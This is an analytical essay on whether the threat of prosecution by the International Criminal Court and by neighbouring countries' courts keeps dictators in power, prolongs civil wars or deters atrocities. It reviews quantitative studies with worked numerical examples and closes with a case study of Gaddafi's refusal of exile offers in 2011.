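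Personalism is only a proxy for this lack of protection. Personalist regimes also differ from others in many other ways, including how violently they tend to end, and one of those differences might explain how they react to trials in neighbouring countries. On the other hand, countries that try former officials are often new democracies, and a dictatorship surrounded by new democracies should, if anything, be more likely to democratise. That makes it harder to attribute the finding to the region rather than the trials.

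*Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2011), an early account of the work, also reports that trials in neighbouring countries had no statistical link with a change from one dictatorship to another. Escribà-Folch and Wright had expected this, because courts usually punish a fallen dictator only after the country has become democratic.

So the trials might affect the ruler, the regime and the wait for democracy by very different amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year a personalist regime has a 3 percent chance of giving way to a democracy and a 5 percent chance of giving way to another dictatorship, and the ruler has a 4 percent chance of dying or being replaced by an insider while the regime survives. If trials in a neighbouring country cut the chance of democracy to 1 percent and left the others unchanged, the ruler's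 average time in office would rise from about eight years to ten and the regime's average life from 12.5 years to almost 17. The average wait for democracy would rise from 33 years to 100, if later dictatorships faced the same odds.

Kim and Sikkink had found that trials reduce repression in countries that hold them, which sounds like the opposite of Escribà-Folch and Wright's result. Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that the same fear of punishment can produce both results, which anticipates Krcmaric's justice dilemma.

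### Amnesties and a guilty opposition

Nalepa and Powell (2016), in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes in Peaceful Transitions*, studied the Court itself and dictators who might retire at home under an amnesty. Dictators have reason to distrust a promise of amnesty. But if the opposition has also killed civilians, trials of the old regime could lead to trials of the opposition's own leaders, so it has a selfish reason to keep the promise and the dictator can believe it. In the choice formula, the opposition's guilt lowers the risk of prison after retirement.

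The Court undermines this arrangement because national amnesties do not bind it. An opposition that has committed crimes can no longer protect the dictator, or itself, from prosecution by the Court. Nalepa and Powell therefore predicted that the opposition's crimes would make a dictator more willing to leave where the Court was weak, but would make little difference where it was strong.

They tested this on data from 1998 to 2007, looking at whether a dictator stepped down peacefully. They measured the Court's strength by whether the country and its neighbours had ratified the Rome Statute, and the opposition's guilt by the number of civilians it had killed. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (2017), where the Court was weak, the predicted chance that a culpable dictator would leave rose from around 50 percent to over 90 percent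 as the number of civilians killed by the opposition went from none to 12,623. Where the Court was strong, the chance stayed just above zero however many civilians the opposition had killed.

These effects look too large. Dictators responsible for killings do not leave peacefully in anything like 50 percent of years, so that figure must describe a particular combination of circumstances, and the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. The results also do not fit the theory. An opposition that has killed nobody has no reason to keep a promise of amnesty, so a dictator facing one should cling to power whether the Court is weak or strong. But the predicted chance of leaving in these cases was still about 50 percent under a weak Court and almost zero under a strong one. Something other than the bargain over amnesty seems to separate the two groups of countries.

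One possible confounder is time. No state had ratified the Rome Statute at the start of 1998, and more than a hundred had by the end of 2007, so the "weak" observations must come disproportionately from the early years. Nalepa and Powell controlled for military spending, natural resources, earlier regime changes and leaders' traits, but anything else that made dictators safer in the mid-2000s might still look like an effect of the Court. Their data also end two years before Bashir's warrant, so if fear of the Court kept these dictators in office, it did so before the Court had issued a warrant for anyone in their position.

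### The Court as a weapon against rivals

*The Politics of Punishment* (Johns and Parente, 2024) explains how joining the Court could keep a dictator in power longer even if he doesn't fear prosecution. When a dictatorship joins, rebels and opposition politicians become liable to prosecution along with the army. But the government controls the police, archives and visas that investigators need. Joining therefore makes violence slightly riskier for the dictator and much riskier for his opponents, so they fight less and he stays in power longer.

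A government can steer the Court in several ways. It can choose what to refer. The Central African Republic has twice referred crimes to the Court, but neither referral covered the atrocities that government forces committed in the north between 2005 and 2008. A government can also influence who testifies. In the trial of the Congolese rebel Thomas Lubanga, the judges rejected evidence that came through several local go-betweens, and at least one of the Court's go-betweens worked for Congolese intelligence. A government can supply documents, too. Much of the evidence against Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, came from rebel radio traffic that Ugandan security forces had intercepted and selected for the prosecutors. Finally, a government can make arrests. The rebel Germain Katanga joined the Congolese army under a peace deal, so the government knew where to find him,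 and it arrested him four months later.

In a 2022 draft, Johns and Parente count 37 warrants and summonses for atrocities up to the end of 2021. Seventeen came after dictatorships referred their own countries to the Court, and 16 of those named people who had been fighting the government. The exception was Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader who had fought for the president of the Central African Republic. A coup had since removed that president, and his successor made the referral, so Bemba was also an enemy of the referring government. He was the main rival of the Congolese president, Joseph Kabila, too, and had forced him into a run-off in 2006. Bemba was in custody in The Hague when Kabila won again in 2011, and the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018. Of the other 20 warrants and summonses, only five named opponents of a government.

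Johns and Parente studied the 31 dictatorships that joined the court between 1998 and 2018, comparing each leader's yearly risk of losing office before and after the country joined. Controlling for wealth, violence, foreign aid, region and how democratic the country was, they found that leaders were about half as likely to lose office in a given year after joining. In Guinea, for example, the estimated yearly risk was 3.8 percent before joining and 2 percent after. At those rates, a leader's chance of lasting ten years rises from 68 percent to 82 percent.

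The estimate is shaky, with a coefficient of −0.73 and a standard error of 0.40. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the earlier odds of losing office to slightly more than the earlier odds. The estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. Without the controls, the odds drop by about 14 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

Part of that gap comes from Bosnia, which accounts for 32 of the 98 changes of leader in the version without controls and is missing from the version with controls for lack of data. Its presidency rotates among three members every eight months, which has nothing to do with dictators falling, so leaving it out is reasonable. The control for democracy is more questionable. If some countries became more democratic after joining and their rulers then lost elections, comparing only equally democratic years hides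 part of what happened. Johns and Parente urge caution, mainly because dictators choose whether to join and will do so when they expect to benefit.

They cite a 2020 article by Barry Hashimoto on why autocrats accept the Court's jurisdiction. Hashimoto, too, thinks joining the Court carries little risk for dictators, because they can limit its investigations, and he suggests that foreign aid can help them fend off rivals at home. If membership brings in aid, a ruler could stay in power longer after joining even if the Court never charged an opponent.

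James Hollyer, writing in 2011 in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, gave another reason for long reigns. An autocrat who accepts a treaty that could put him on trial if he loses power shows the opposition that he intends to keep it. Knowing that he fears prosecution, his opponents may give up, which helps him stay in office. Hollyer's work with Peter Rosendorff concerned the UN Convention Against Torture rather than the Court.

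### Telling fear from advantage

Nalepa and Powell measured the Court's strength by ratification, which also lets a dictator refer his enemies to the Court. Their finding that dictators under a "strong" Court hardly ever step down is therefore also what Johns and Parente would expect. These rulers might have stayed because they feared prosecution or because their opponents did. Falling violence doesn't show which explanation is right, because fear of prosecution would lead both dictators and rebels to kill fewer people.

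Nalepa and Powell found that their main result, the effect of the opposition's crimes where the Court was weak, largely held whatever the dictator's own level of guilt. If dictators stay in power to avoid trial, the effect should be strongest among those with the worst records. The finding therefore fits poorly with that explanation, though less so if even modest crimes are enough to worry them.

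The 17 cases from dictators' own referrals show that rulers can aim the Court at their enemies, but not that doing so kept anyone in power. Those cases came from only four countries: Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali. In the other 27 dictatorships that joined, no referral by the government had led to a warrant, so the advantage would have to come from the threat of one. A useful test would be whether leaders lasted longer mainly where an armed opposition had reason to fear the Court.

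Yoweri Museveni of Uganda fits Johns and Parente's account best. He joined the Court in 2002 while under pressure to legalise opposition parties, and soon afterwards referred the Lord's Resistance Army to it. The Court issued warrants for five of the group's leaders and for no one in Uganda's army. Museveni was still president more than twenty years after joining. But he had already ruled for 16 years before that, and in 2005 parliament removed the limit on his terms, which probably did more to keep him in power than the Court did.

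The clearest evidence that fear keeps dictators in power longer comes from trials in neighbouring countries. When another government prosecutes its former generals, a dictator gains no new power and can't use the trial against his own opponents, so it serves only as a warning. The warning seems to matter in personalist regimes, where a fallen ruler has the least protection, but not elsewhere. That pattern is hard to explain by any political advantage rulers gain from prosecutions. The fall in exile among culpable leaders after 1998 also suggests fear, since the Court's usefulness against rebels would give a beaten ruler no reason to avoid exile.

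### What trials do to the countries that hold them

Critics sometimes add that domestic trials also endanger new democracies. In *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, López and Dancy (2026) tested this on countries that began a democratic transition between 1970 and 2020. They counted trials of state agents for human rights violations, trials of high-ranking officials, and convictions, and examined how each count related to eight outcomes from V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for wealth, population and past abuses.

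Trials had no significant effect on the independence of the courts or on whether elections were free and fair, and they did not make losing parties less willing to accept results. They were associated with more participation in political associations, and convictions were associated with more demonstrations for democracy. But both trials and convictions were also associated with greater polarisation, and convictions with more activity by movements opposed to the political system. Polarisation may be partly a cause of the trials, since opposing sides in bitterly divided countries may have more reason to put each other's leaders on trial. López and Dancy call for more research on cause and effect.

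If trials made incumbents hold on to power by any means, as critics argue, elections should have become less fair as trials accumulated, and they did not. But the study included only countries that had already begun a transition. It left out any dictatorship whose ruler saw trials in neighbouring countries and refused to step down, so it can't show how many transitions the fear of trial prevented.

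In Guatemala, López and Dancy's main case, prosecutors helped cut one presidency short and nearly blocked another. They accused President Otto Pérez Molina of corruption in 2015, mass protests followed, and he resigned and was in jail within hours. Eight years later, the public prosecutor's office tried to stop Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate who had won the presidency, from taking office. He was sworn in after a ten-hour delay. As with Johns and Parente's dictators, the effect of prosecution depended largely on who controlled the prosecutors.

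### Leader, regime or democracy

Only Johns and Parente measured how long leaders stay in office, so only their finding could support the claim that the Court "lengthened tenure". But in their data, longer tenure followed membership in the Court, not prosecution, and they say the leaders' opponents had the most to fear from it. Anyone who cites the result as proof that rulers stay in office to escape The Hague is making an argument that Johns and Parente do not.

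Nalepa and Powell's result is about how dictators leave, not how long they stay. A ruler who refuses to step down peacefully may rule for another twenty years or die in a coup the next month, and both count the same way in a study of peaceful exits. Their finding supports the claim that peaceful departures were rarer where the Court was strong, though the reason is in doubt, as discussed above.

The best evidence that fear of prosecution has a delaying effect is Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding that it delays democracy under personalist rulers. Their regimes probably also last somewhat longer, since nothing suggests that other kinds of overthrow become more common to offset the delay in democracy. The effect on the ruler's own time in office could be as small as the two years in the invented example. The trials took place in the national courts of neighbouring countries, so the finding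 is weak evidence of how a warrant from The Hague affects the person it names. Bashir stayed in power for ten years after his warrant, but no statistical study can establish how long he would have lasted without it.

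## Do prosecutions lengthen civil wars, and do they prevent atrocities?

The critics' argument matters most in civil wars, where a ruler's two extra years in office can mean tens of thousands of deaths. But if the threat of prosecution also stops some rulers from killing civilians, the Court might prevent more deaths than it causes. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly separately and with different data.

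### Wars the Court got involved in

Alyssa Prorok tested the critics' claim in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), using civil conflicts in 48 countries between 2002 and 2013, the Court's first eleven years. She divided each conflict into pairs of a government and one rebel group, because a government may settle with one group while it fights another. She then examined whether a pair was less likely to stop fighting once the Court became involved. She counted investigations, warrants and preliminary examinations, in which the prosecutor decides whether to open an investigation, so the Court could count as involved in a war years before its judges named a suspect.

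Prorok's theory starts from the danger leaders face when they make peace. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025), she gives the example of Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou, the leader of a Kurdish party in Iran, whom assassins killed during talks with Iranian representatives in 1989. The Court adds to the danger because an opponent or a mediator might seize a wanted leader at talks, so these leaders stay away. An amnesty is also worth less to them because the Court need not respect it. When Yoweri Museveni offered an amnesty to the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army in 2006, a spokesperson for the Court replied that Uganda still had an obligation to help arrest them.

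Prorok found no sign that the Court's involvement helped to end wars. It made wars significantly less likely to end when leaders had little reason to fear punishment at home, and this effect shrank as the danger at home grew. She argues that domestic punishment often means execution or torture, so a leader who expects it will hardly worry about imprisonment in The Hague.

The choice formula from the first section gives the same pattern if retirement at home replaces exile. Victory is still worth 100, defeat 0 and prison in The Hague 10. A leader with a reliable amnesty might value retirement at home at 70, and so would fight on only if his chance of winning were above 70 percent. If the Court creates a 50 percent risk of transfer to The Hague, retirement is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40, and the leader fights on if his chance of winning is above 40 percent. For a leader whose enemies would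 probably kill him, retirement at home might be worth only 5, and the same 50 percent chance of transfer would raise its value slightly, to 7.5.

The result depends on a small number of wars. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, counted only six civil wars among the eight countries where the Court had opened investigations. Preliminary examinations add a few more, such as Colombia and Afghanistan.

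The Court also tends to get involved where a war is especially brutal and local courts have failed, and such wars might last longer anyway. Prorok tried to correct for this and still found that the Court's involvement went with longer wars where leaders had less to fear at home. That pattern is some reassurance, because if the Court simply picked intractable wars, its involvement should go with longer wars whatever leaders feared at home. But it doesn't settle the matter, because wars whose leaders expect severe punishment at home may already be so hard to end that the Court can do little to prolong them.

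Kim (2026), in *The Double Bind of International Justice*, found the opposite for rebel groups with bases abroad, which make up more than half of all rebel groups. Once the Court had opened an investigation in the rebels' home country, their wars were about four times as likely to end at any given point. This difference disappeared if the country hosting the rebels was also trying foreigners for crimes committed elsewhere. Kim argues that rebels who face prosecution on both sides of the border can neither settle nor flee, so they keep up a low-level war.

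Kim's fourfold figure may reflect the period studied. The conflicts go back to 1946, but the Court could not have investigated any war before 2002, so the estimate partly compares wars of the 2000s with Cold War conflicts that the superpowers kept supplied. Prorok's shorter period avoids this problem. Kim's figure for rebels who face prosecution on both sides of the border is even less reliable. It multiplies the chance of a war ending by less than a millionth, which usually means that no war in that small group ended.

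### Wars under culpable leaders

Krcmaric compared civil wars under culpable leaders with those under other leaders, whether or not the Court was involved. He used the same definition of culpability as in his work on exile and again divided the data at 1998. Before then, wars lasted about as long under culpable leaders as under others. Afterwards, a war was half as likely to end under a culpable leader as under another leader. For example, if a fifth of wars ended each year under other leaders, a tenth would end each year under culpable ones, and those wars would last ten years on average instead of five.

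Longer wars give armies more time to kill 1,000 civilians, so culpable leaders will tend to turn up in long wars whether or not any court threatens them. But that was as true in 1975 as in 2005, so it does not explain why the gap appeared only after 1998. British police also arrested Pinochet for reasons unrelated to other countries' civil wars, so the arrest can be treated as an external shock.

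An objection to his work on exile also applies here and is harder to answer. If prosecutions deter cautious leaders, those who still commit atrocities will be a more reckless group, and reckless leaders may fight longer anyway. So the more effective the deterrence, the less we can learn about the effect of losing exile by comparing the two eras.

### A leader in danger at home

Researchers often cite Prorok and Krcmaric together because both conclude that international justice prolongs wars, but they disagree about which leaders' wars it prolongs. On Krcmaric's theory, rulers whose own people would execute them if they gave up power lose the most from prosecutions, because they need exile. Prorok expects the Court to affect these rulers least, because a trial in The Hague is better for them than execution at home.

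Much of the disagreement between Krcmaric and Prorok comes from how they see exile. Krcmaric treats it as a "golden parachute", a comfortable retirement like Idi Amin's. Prorok lists it among the punishments that leaders fear, along with prison and execution. They also use "culpable" differently. In her doctoral dissertation, Prorok applied it to leaders whom their followers and opponents held responsible for the war, whether or not those leaders had killed civilians.

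Both findings can be right, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose that safe exile is worth 60, and that the risk of being handed over from exile rose from zero before 1998 to 80 percent afterwards. Suppose also that a leader who retires at home has a 50 percent risk of being transferred to The Hague if the Court is involved in the war, and no risk otherwise. The table shows the value of each leader's best way out. A leader fights on if the percentage chance of winning is higher than that value.

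| Leader | Before 1998 | After 1998, Court not involved | After 1998, Court involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at home (retirement there worth 70) | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| In danger at home (retirement there worth 5) | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Krcmaric compares wars before and after 1998, so he would see the endangered leader's figure drop from 60 to 20. Prorok compares wars with and without the Court after 2002, when the endangered leader had already lost safe exile, so she would see a change only for the leader who was safe at home.

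This holds only if culpable leaders had stopped trusting exile before the Court took an interest in them. If exile had stayed safe until then, the Court's involvement would have cut the endangered leader's figure from 60 to 20, and Prorok should have found her largest effect where she found her smallest. Alternatively, most of the leaders in her data may never have had the option of comfortable exile. Half of them led rebel groups, and few governments would welcome a guerrilla commander as Saudi Arabia welcomed Amin. Grouping Krcmaric's wars by how much danger the ruler faced at home would help show which explanation is right.

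### Kony, Ntaganda and Kushayb

Joseph Kony led the Lord's Resistance Army, which had fought Uganda's government since the late 1980s, and was one of five commanders named in the Court's 2005 warrants. Talks in Juba, in what is now South Sudan, produced a peace agreement, but Kony did not come to the signing in April 2008. Prorok attributes his absence to fear of arrest. Kim mentions reports that Kony asked lawyers about the Court and gave up on the talks once he realised that an amnesty would not protect him from it. That December Uganda's army attacked his camps, and his fighters massacred hundreds of Congolese villagers over the following weeks.

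Kony's case fits Prorok's theory quite well. Uganda was offering to let him come home, and the Court made that offer worth much less. But earlier talks with the group had collapsed in 1994, long before the Court existed, and Kony had other reasons to distrust Museveni. The warrants may even have helped start the Juba talks, which began the following year. Dancy's (2024) review of the research, *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, notes that the Court's actions can sometimes push armed groups into bargaining.

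Bosco Ntaganda's career shows how the same warrant can have opposite effects on one man. The Court had wanted Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, since 2006, but the government made him a general under a peace deal, and he lived openly in Goma. In March 2012 the Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, his former superior. The following month President Joseph Kabila called for Ntaganda's arrest, and Ntaganda's allies in the army mutinied and formed a rebel group called M23. Dancy cites Michael Broache, who found that child recruitment and atrocities rose around the time of Lubanga's conviction. A year later M23 had split, and the rival faction was hunting Ntaganda. He walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague, where he later received a 30-year sentence. Broache found that violence declined after the surrender.

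While Ntaganda was safe at home, he had a reason to fight because he risked losing that safety. Once his own side wanted to kill him, the Court was his best option. Prorok's theory can explain both situations, though Congo's army had grievances of its own and might have mutinied without him.

Ali Kushayb, a leader of the Janjaweed militias in Darfur, gave himself up in 2020, thirteen years after the Court issued its warrant. His protector, Omar al-Bashir, had been overthrown the year before, leaving Kushayb vulnerable. The Court convicted him in 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years.

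Ntaganda and Kushayb surrendered in roughly the circumstances that Gilligan's model predicts, but neither surrender clearly ended a war. M23 lost several months after Ntaganda's surrender, after a UN brigade joined the Congolese army's offensive. The surrenders are also weak evidence about how a head of state would behave, because neither man ran a country. A president in the same trouble usually has an aircraft and at least one friendly government to turn to.

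### Evidence that the Court deters atrocities

Jo and Simmons ran the first large test of whether the Court prevents killings. From 1989 to 2011, they followed 264 rebel groups and the 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945. They recorded the number of civilians that government forces and rebels intentionally killed each year, according to media reports. About half the countries had joined the Court by 2011, so Jo and Simmons could compare members with non-members and the years before 2002 with the years after.

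They expected the Court to deter crimes in two ways. Prosecutorial deterrence is their term for the fear of trial. Social deterrence comes from how others react to a crime, for example if donors cut off aid or civilian supporters desert a rebel group. A court with few prisoners might still deter by drawing attention to crimes that others will punish.

Jo and Simmons found that the Court deters some governments, and those rebels who want to be recognised as legitimate, such as separatists, who need other countries to recognise the state they hope to found. On average the effect was stronger for governments than for rebels, but they concede that it was slight or absent in Sudan and Libya, where the Court had charged the rulers themselves. They describe the evidence, in OpenGlobalRights' *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, as just enough to justify international support for the Court.

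One weakness, which Jo and Simmons acknowledge, is that liberal reform may lead a government both to join the Court and to stop killing its citizens. Dancy's figures on new wars may have the same weakness. Between 1998 and 2020, a new civil conflict broke out in 3.3 percent of the years that countries spent as members, compared with 6.1 percent for non-members. But many members are peaceful democracies, which risked little by joining.

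Jo and Simmons also accuse many of the Court's critics of inconsistency for saying that the Court is too weak to deter atrocities, yet frightening enough to keep leaders fighting. The criticism is fair, but the critics can answer that a charge may seem unlikely beforehand and still matter a great deal once it is made. Suppose a leader planning a massacre sees a 5 percent chance that any court will ever charge him, and that a charge would reduce the value of his exile from 60 points to 20. His expected loss is 5 percent of 40, or 2 points, which would hardly stop anyone. If a court does charge him, he loses the full 40 points and has a strong reason to fight on.

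This answer is a problem for the critics because it limits the harm to the few leaders whom a court has named, while Krcmaric's figure covers every culpable leader since 1998. If all of those leaders feared prosecution enough to fight longer, the same fear should have led other leaders to kill fewer people.

Later research is more mixed. Jacqueline McAllister (2023) studied civil wars in Africa and found signs that the Court deterred atrocities by rebels but not by governments. Jo and Simmons, by contrast, found that governments responded more. Dancy suggests that rebels have been more vulnerable to arrest, which is consistent with dictators having steered the Court towards their enemies.

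Michael Broache and Juhi Kore (2023) studied sexual violence and found no sign that the Court prevents it. Their results suggest that its involvement may worsen sexual violence by government forces, though Dancy points out that they offer no general explanation for why. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the Court got involved in places where such crimes were already rising. A court may also affect killing and rape differently. A massacre often follows an order from above, while commanders may tolerate rape without ordering it. A commander who fears prosecution may find it easier to withhold an order than to discipline an army.

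Hillebrecht (2016), in *The Deterrent Effects of the International Criminal Court*, modelled daily violence against civilians in Libya's 2011 war. She found that it dropped after the Court's press releases, the opening of the investigation and the prosecutor's request for warrants. Daily data can show changes just after an announcement that yearly counts miss. But NATO was bombing the government's forces for much of the same period, which may explain some of the drop. The drop is also compatible with Jo and Simmons's finding of little effect in Libya, if commanders paused after each announcement and then resumed.

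Kenya had no civil war, but some 1,100 people died in violence after its 2007 election. Dutton and Alleblas conclude in *Lessons from Kenya* that deterrence depended on how involved the Court was. Joining the Court made little difference to the behaviour of the police and other state agents, and killings declined only once the prosecutor had opened an investigation and then brought cases. Another possible explanation is political. Two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, had been on opposite sides in 2007 but ran together in 2013, partly on a promise to resist foreign interference, and won. Most of the fighting had been between their supporters, so the alliance removed much of the reason for it. The Court may have prevented violence unintentionally, by giving two rivals a reason to unite against it.

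Dancy's statistical work finds less mass violence in countries whose citizens have received more and longer sentences from international courts. He thinks sentences work mainly by expressing a norm and frighten few people. But international courts usually pass sentence years after the crimes, often when the war is over. Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia would have had less killing in the 2000s than in the 1990s even without any convictions.

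### The fall in mass killing after 1998

Krcmaric makes the largest claim about deterrence. He estimates that leaders after 1998 were less than one-sixth as likely to begin a mass killing as leaders before. He argues that rulers now know a massacre will leave them without a safe way to give up power.

A numerical example illustrates his argument. Suppose a ruler without scruples values staying in power at 100 and exile at 60, and has a 70 percent chance of staying. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. If courts don't matter, any massacre that raises the chance of staying looks worthwhile. If a massacre makes exile unsafe and cuts its value to 20, it must raise the chance of staying above 85 percent to be worthwhile, since 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 is also 88. The threat of prosecution therefore deters this ruler from massacres that would raise the chance of staying by less than 15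 percentage points.

For a ruler with a 30 percent chance of staying in power, the same calculation gives 35 points, and for one with a 95 percent chance it gives 2.5. Prosecution should therefore restrain rulers most when they are already in trouble, and hardly restrain secure ones, who don't expect to need exile. It should also stop deterring rulers once they have ordered a massacre, because they have already lost the prospect of safe exile and so have reason to order another for any improvement in their odds.

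Krcmaric's example of this restraint is Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. In October 2014 crowds burned the parliament over his attempt to extend his rule, and the next day he resigned and left the country without ordering mass killing. The threat of prosecution should most affect rulers like him, who are in trouble and have a neighbour willing to take them. But it is far from clear that his army would have obeyed an order to fire on the crowds.

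It is unclear how much of the sixfold fall is due to courts, because so much else changed. The years before 1998 include the major communist purges and famines, and the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965 and under the Khmer Rouge. They also include the Cold War's guerrilla wars, in which armies with superpower backing killed villagers to deprive rebels of support. By the late 1990s few governments were still trying to remake whole societies by force, and Washington and Moscow had stopped paying for most of those wars. More countries were democracies, and the UN was sending more peacekeepers. Each of these changes would have reduced mass killing even without prosecutions.

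It would help to compare the years after 1998 only with 1989 to 1997, as Krcmaric did for exile. But those nine years include the Rwandan genocide and the wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia, so one would expect a lull afterwards anyway. The number of cases is also small. To take invented figures, six in every thousand leaders might have begun a mass killing each year before 1998, and one in every thousand afterwards. With some 190 leaders in power at a time, there would be two or three new mass killings in the twelve years to 2010, and reclassifying a single episode would shift the estimate a great deal.

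The period since then has been bloodier. Government forces killed thousands of civilians in Syria from 2011, South Sudan from 2013, Myanmar in 2017 and Ethiopia from 2020. None of these countries had joined the Court. This is what we would expect if membership deters atrocities, but also if dangerous governments avoid joining. The Philippines and Bangladesh are harder to reconcile with deterrence, because both were members when Duterte's police began killing thousands of drug suspects in 2016 and when Hasina's forces fired on protesters in 2024. Duterte had just won an election and, by the calculation above, had little reason to think about exile. But Hasina was at risk of losing power, so if the threat of prosecution restrains any leader, it should have restrained her.

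## Libya 2011: Muammar Gaddafi

Libya's civil war is the best-known example cited by the Court's critics. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled for 41 years when the uprising began. He turned down every offer of exile, and rebels killed him eight months into the uprising, while he was still under a warrant. Judging whether the Court influenced his choice requires knowing who offered him what, and when.

### From the uprising to Gaddafi's death

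Protests broke out in the eastern city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011, a month after Tunisia's president fled his country. Security forces fired on demonstrators and then on mourners. On the night of 20 February Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the ruler's son and presumed heir, went on television and promised to fight "until the last bullet". Two days later his father said he would never leave Libya and would die there as a martyr.

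The Court had no role in Libya when they gave those speeches. The UN Security Council referred Libya to it on 26 February in Resolution 1970, which passed by 15 votes to none, according to Human Rights Watch. Libya had never joined the Court, so only the Council could refer it. The resolution also froze Gaddafi's foreign assets and banned him from travelling, though a Council committee could allow journeys that would help bring peace.

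Syracuse University's *Mapping the Libyan Conflict* (2013) dates the rebels' emergence as an organised fighting force to the same day. Their political leadership, the National Transitional Council, was based in Benghazi. On 17 March, as Gaddafi's troops closed in on the city, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. French, British and American aircraft attacked two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign.

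In April a panel of African presidents brought an African Union peace plan to Tripoli. It called for a ceasefire, including an end to NATO's air strikes, and for talks between the two sides. Gaddafi accepted it, but the rebels rejected it at once because it did not require him and his sons to leave politics.

On 27 June the judges issued warrants for Gaddafi, Saif and Abdullah al-Senussi, the intelligence chief, on suspicion of murder and persecution as crimes against humanity. They had needed only four months from the referral. In Darfur they had needed two years, as Kersten (2014), in *Justice in Conflict*, points out. (Mark Kersten's thesis, which draws on about 80 interviews in Libya, Uganda and at the Court, is the fullest study of the Court's part in the war.)

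By then the front had hardly moved for weeks, and some NATO governments were losing patience. The rebels broke the stalemate in August and took Tripoli on the 21st. Gaddafi withdrew to Sirte, near his birthplace, where rebels captured and killed him on 20 October. They also killed his son Mutassim and his army chief in captivity, according to MERIP's *Was the Libya Intervention Necessary* (2011). The judges withdrew his warrant a month later.

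### The offers

Kersten lists seven countries that press reports named as willing to take Gaddafi in, but does not give a date for each. The table lists them with the other proposals that would have let him retire.

| When, in 2011 | Who | Proposal | Host a member of the Court? | Gaddafi's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The rebel council's chairman, Mustafa Abdul Jalil | Libyans would not pursue him for his crimes if he left within 72 hours | no host named | stayed |
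| Before the warrant | Uganda | refuge if he wanted to retire there | yes | stayed |
| Undated | Chad, Malawi, Venezuela | refuge | yes | stayed |
| Undated | Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Zimbabwe | refuge | no | stayed |
| Before the warrant | The rebel council's foreign minister | no objection to his going to a country outside the Court | no | told South Africa's president in May that he would not leave |
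| June, before the warrant | Turkey | guarantees, and help in moving wherever he liked | no host named | no reply, according to Turkey |
| July, after the warrant | NATO governments, privately | no objection to exile in a state such as Belarus or Zimbabwe | no | stayed |
| July, after the warrant | Abdul Jalil, with support from France | retirement inside Libya, out of politics and under international supervision | no, but the referral obliged Libya to cooperate | no agreement |

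Some of these were hardly offers. *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume*, a post on Kersten's blog Justice in Conflict from before the warrant, quotes a Ugandan spokesperson as saying "We have soft spots for asylum-seekers," which expresses only a willingness to consider an application. Qatar was an odd refuge because it was arming the rebels. Venezuela was doubtful because, as an ICC member, it would have had to arrest Gaddafi once the judges issued the warrant, although a senior rebel official named it to Kersten as a place he could have gone.

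Zimbabwe was the most credible host on the list because it was not a member of the Court, had little Western goodwill to lose, and had sheltered Ethiopia's former dictator Mengistu for twenty years.

Nobody offered Gaddafi exile until after the situation in Libya had been referred to the Court. At least three proposals came before the warrant, and he accepted none of them. Offers continued after the warrant. Weeks after it was issued, France's foreign minister and Abdul Jalil suggested that he could retire inside Libya, and Britain's foreign secretary said his fate was a question for Libyans. The Court replied that he had to be arrested.

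### The argument that the Court closed the exit

Much of the best-known commentary on the warrant was written before it was issued. The lawyer Philippe Sands wrote in *The Guardian* on 4 May, before the prosecutor had requested a warrant, that one would make Gaddafi "dig in his heels". Jackson Diehl of the *Washington Post* blamed the civil war largely on Gaddafi's "international prosecution" on 5 June, three weeks before the judges acted. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, warned that insisting on both departure and a trial would practically guarantee that he stayed to the end. These writers were reacting to the referral and the threat of charges. They may still have been right, but their articles are not evidence of the warrant's effect.

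Krcmaric compares Gaddafi with Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who fled to Saudi Arabia in January 2011. He argues that Ben Ali, who had not used overwhelming force against protesters, could expect little pressure on his host to hand him over, while Gaddafi could expect a great deal. But Ben Ali left when key figures in his regime deserted him. Gaddafi also suffered desertions, including those of his foreign and interior ministers, but he kept enough troops to hold Tripoli for six months, which gave him a reason to stay that had nothing to do with courts.

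Krcmaric's book examines the Libyan case in more detail to show how prosecution lengthens wars. For leaders who died, he relies partly on the accounts of surviving deputies. The Libyan testimony that best supports his argument comes from Mansour Dhao, Gaddafi's security chief, who was with Gaddafi in Sirte and spoke to a reporter after his own capture by the rebels. Dhao recalled Gaddafi pacing a small room and saying, "I am wanted by the International Criminal Court. No country will accept me." According to Dhao, Gaddafi added that he would rather die at Libyan hands.

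If Dhao remembered correctly, Gaddafi was thinking about the Court and believed it had left him nowhere to go, as the critics would predict. Kersten gives the remark little weight because Gaddafi had already been refusing exile for months. The remark is also one man's recollection, given in custody, and it includes a second motive, a preference for dying at home, which would have been reason enough to stay even without the Court.

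There is better support for the narrower claim that the warrant limited where Gaddafi could go into exile. Alex de Waal, a specialist on African conflicts who studied the African Union's mediation, argues that the warrants threatened to close off a quiet exile because several possible hosts were members of the Court. Western governments seem to have agreed, since by July they were looking only at non-members. The warrant probably ruled out Uganda, Chad and Malawi, at least formally, and left Zimbabwe as an option.

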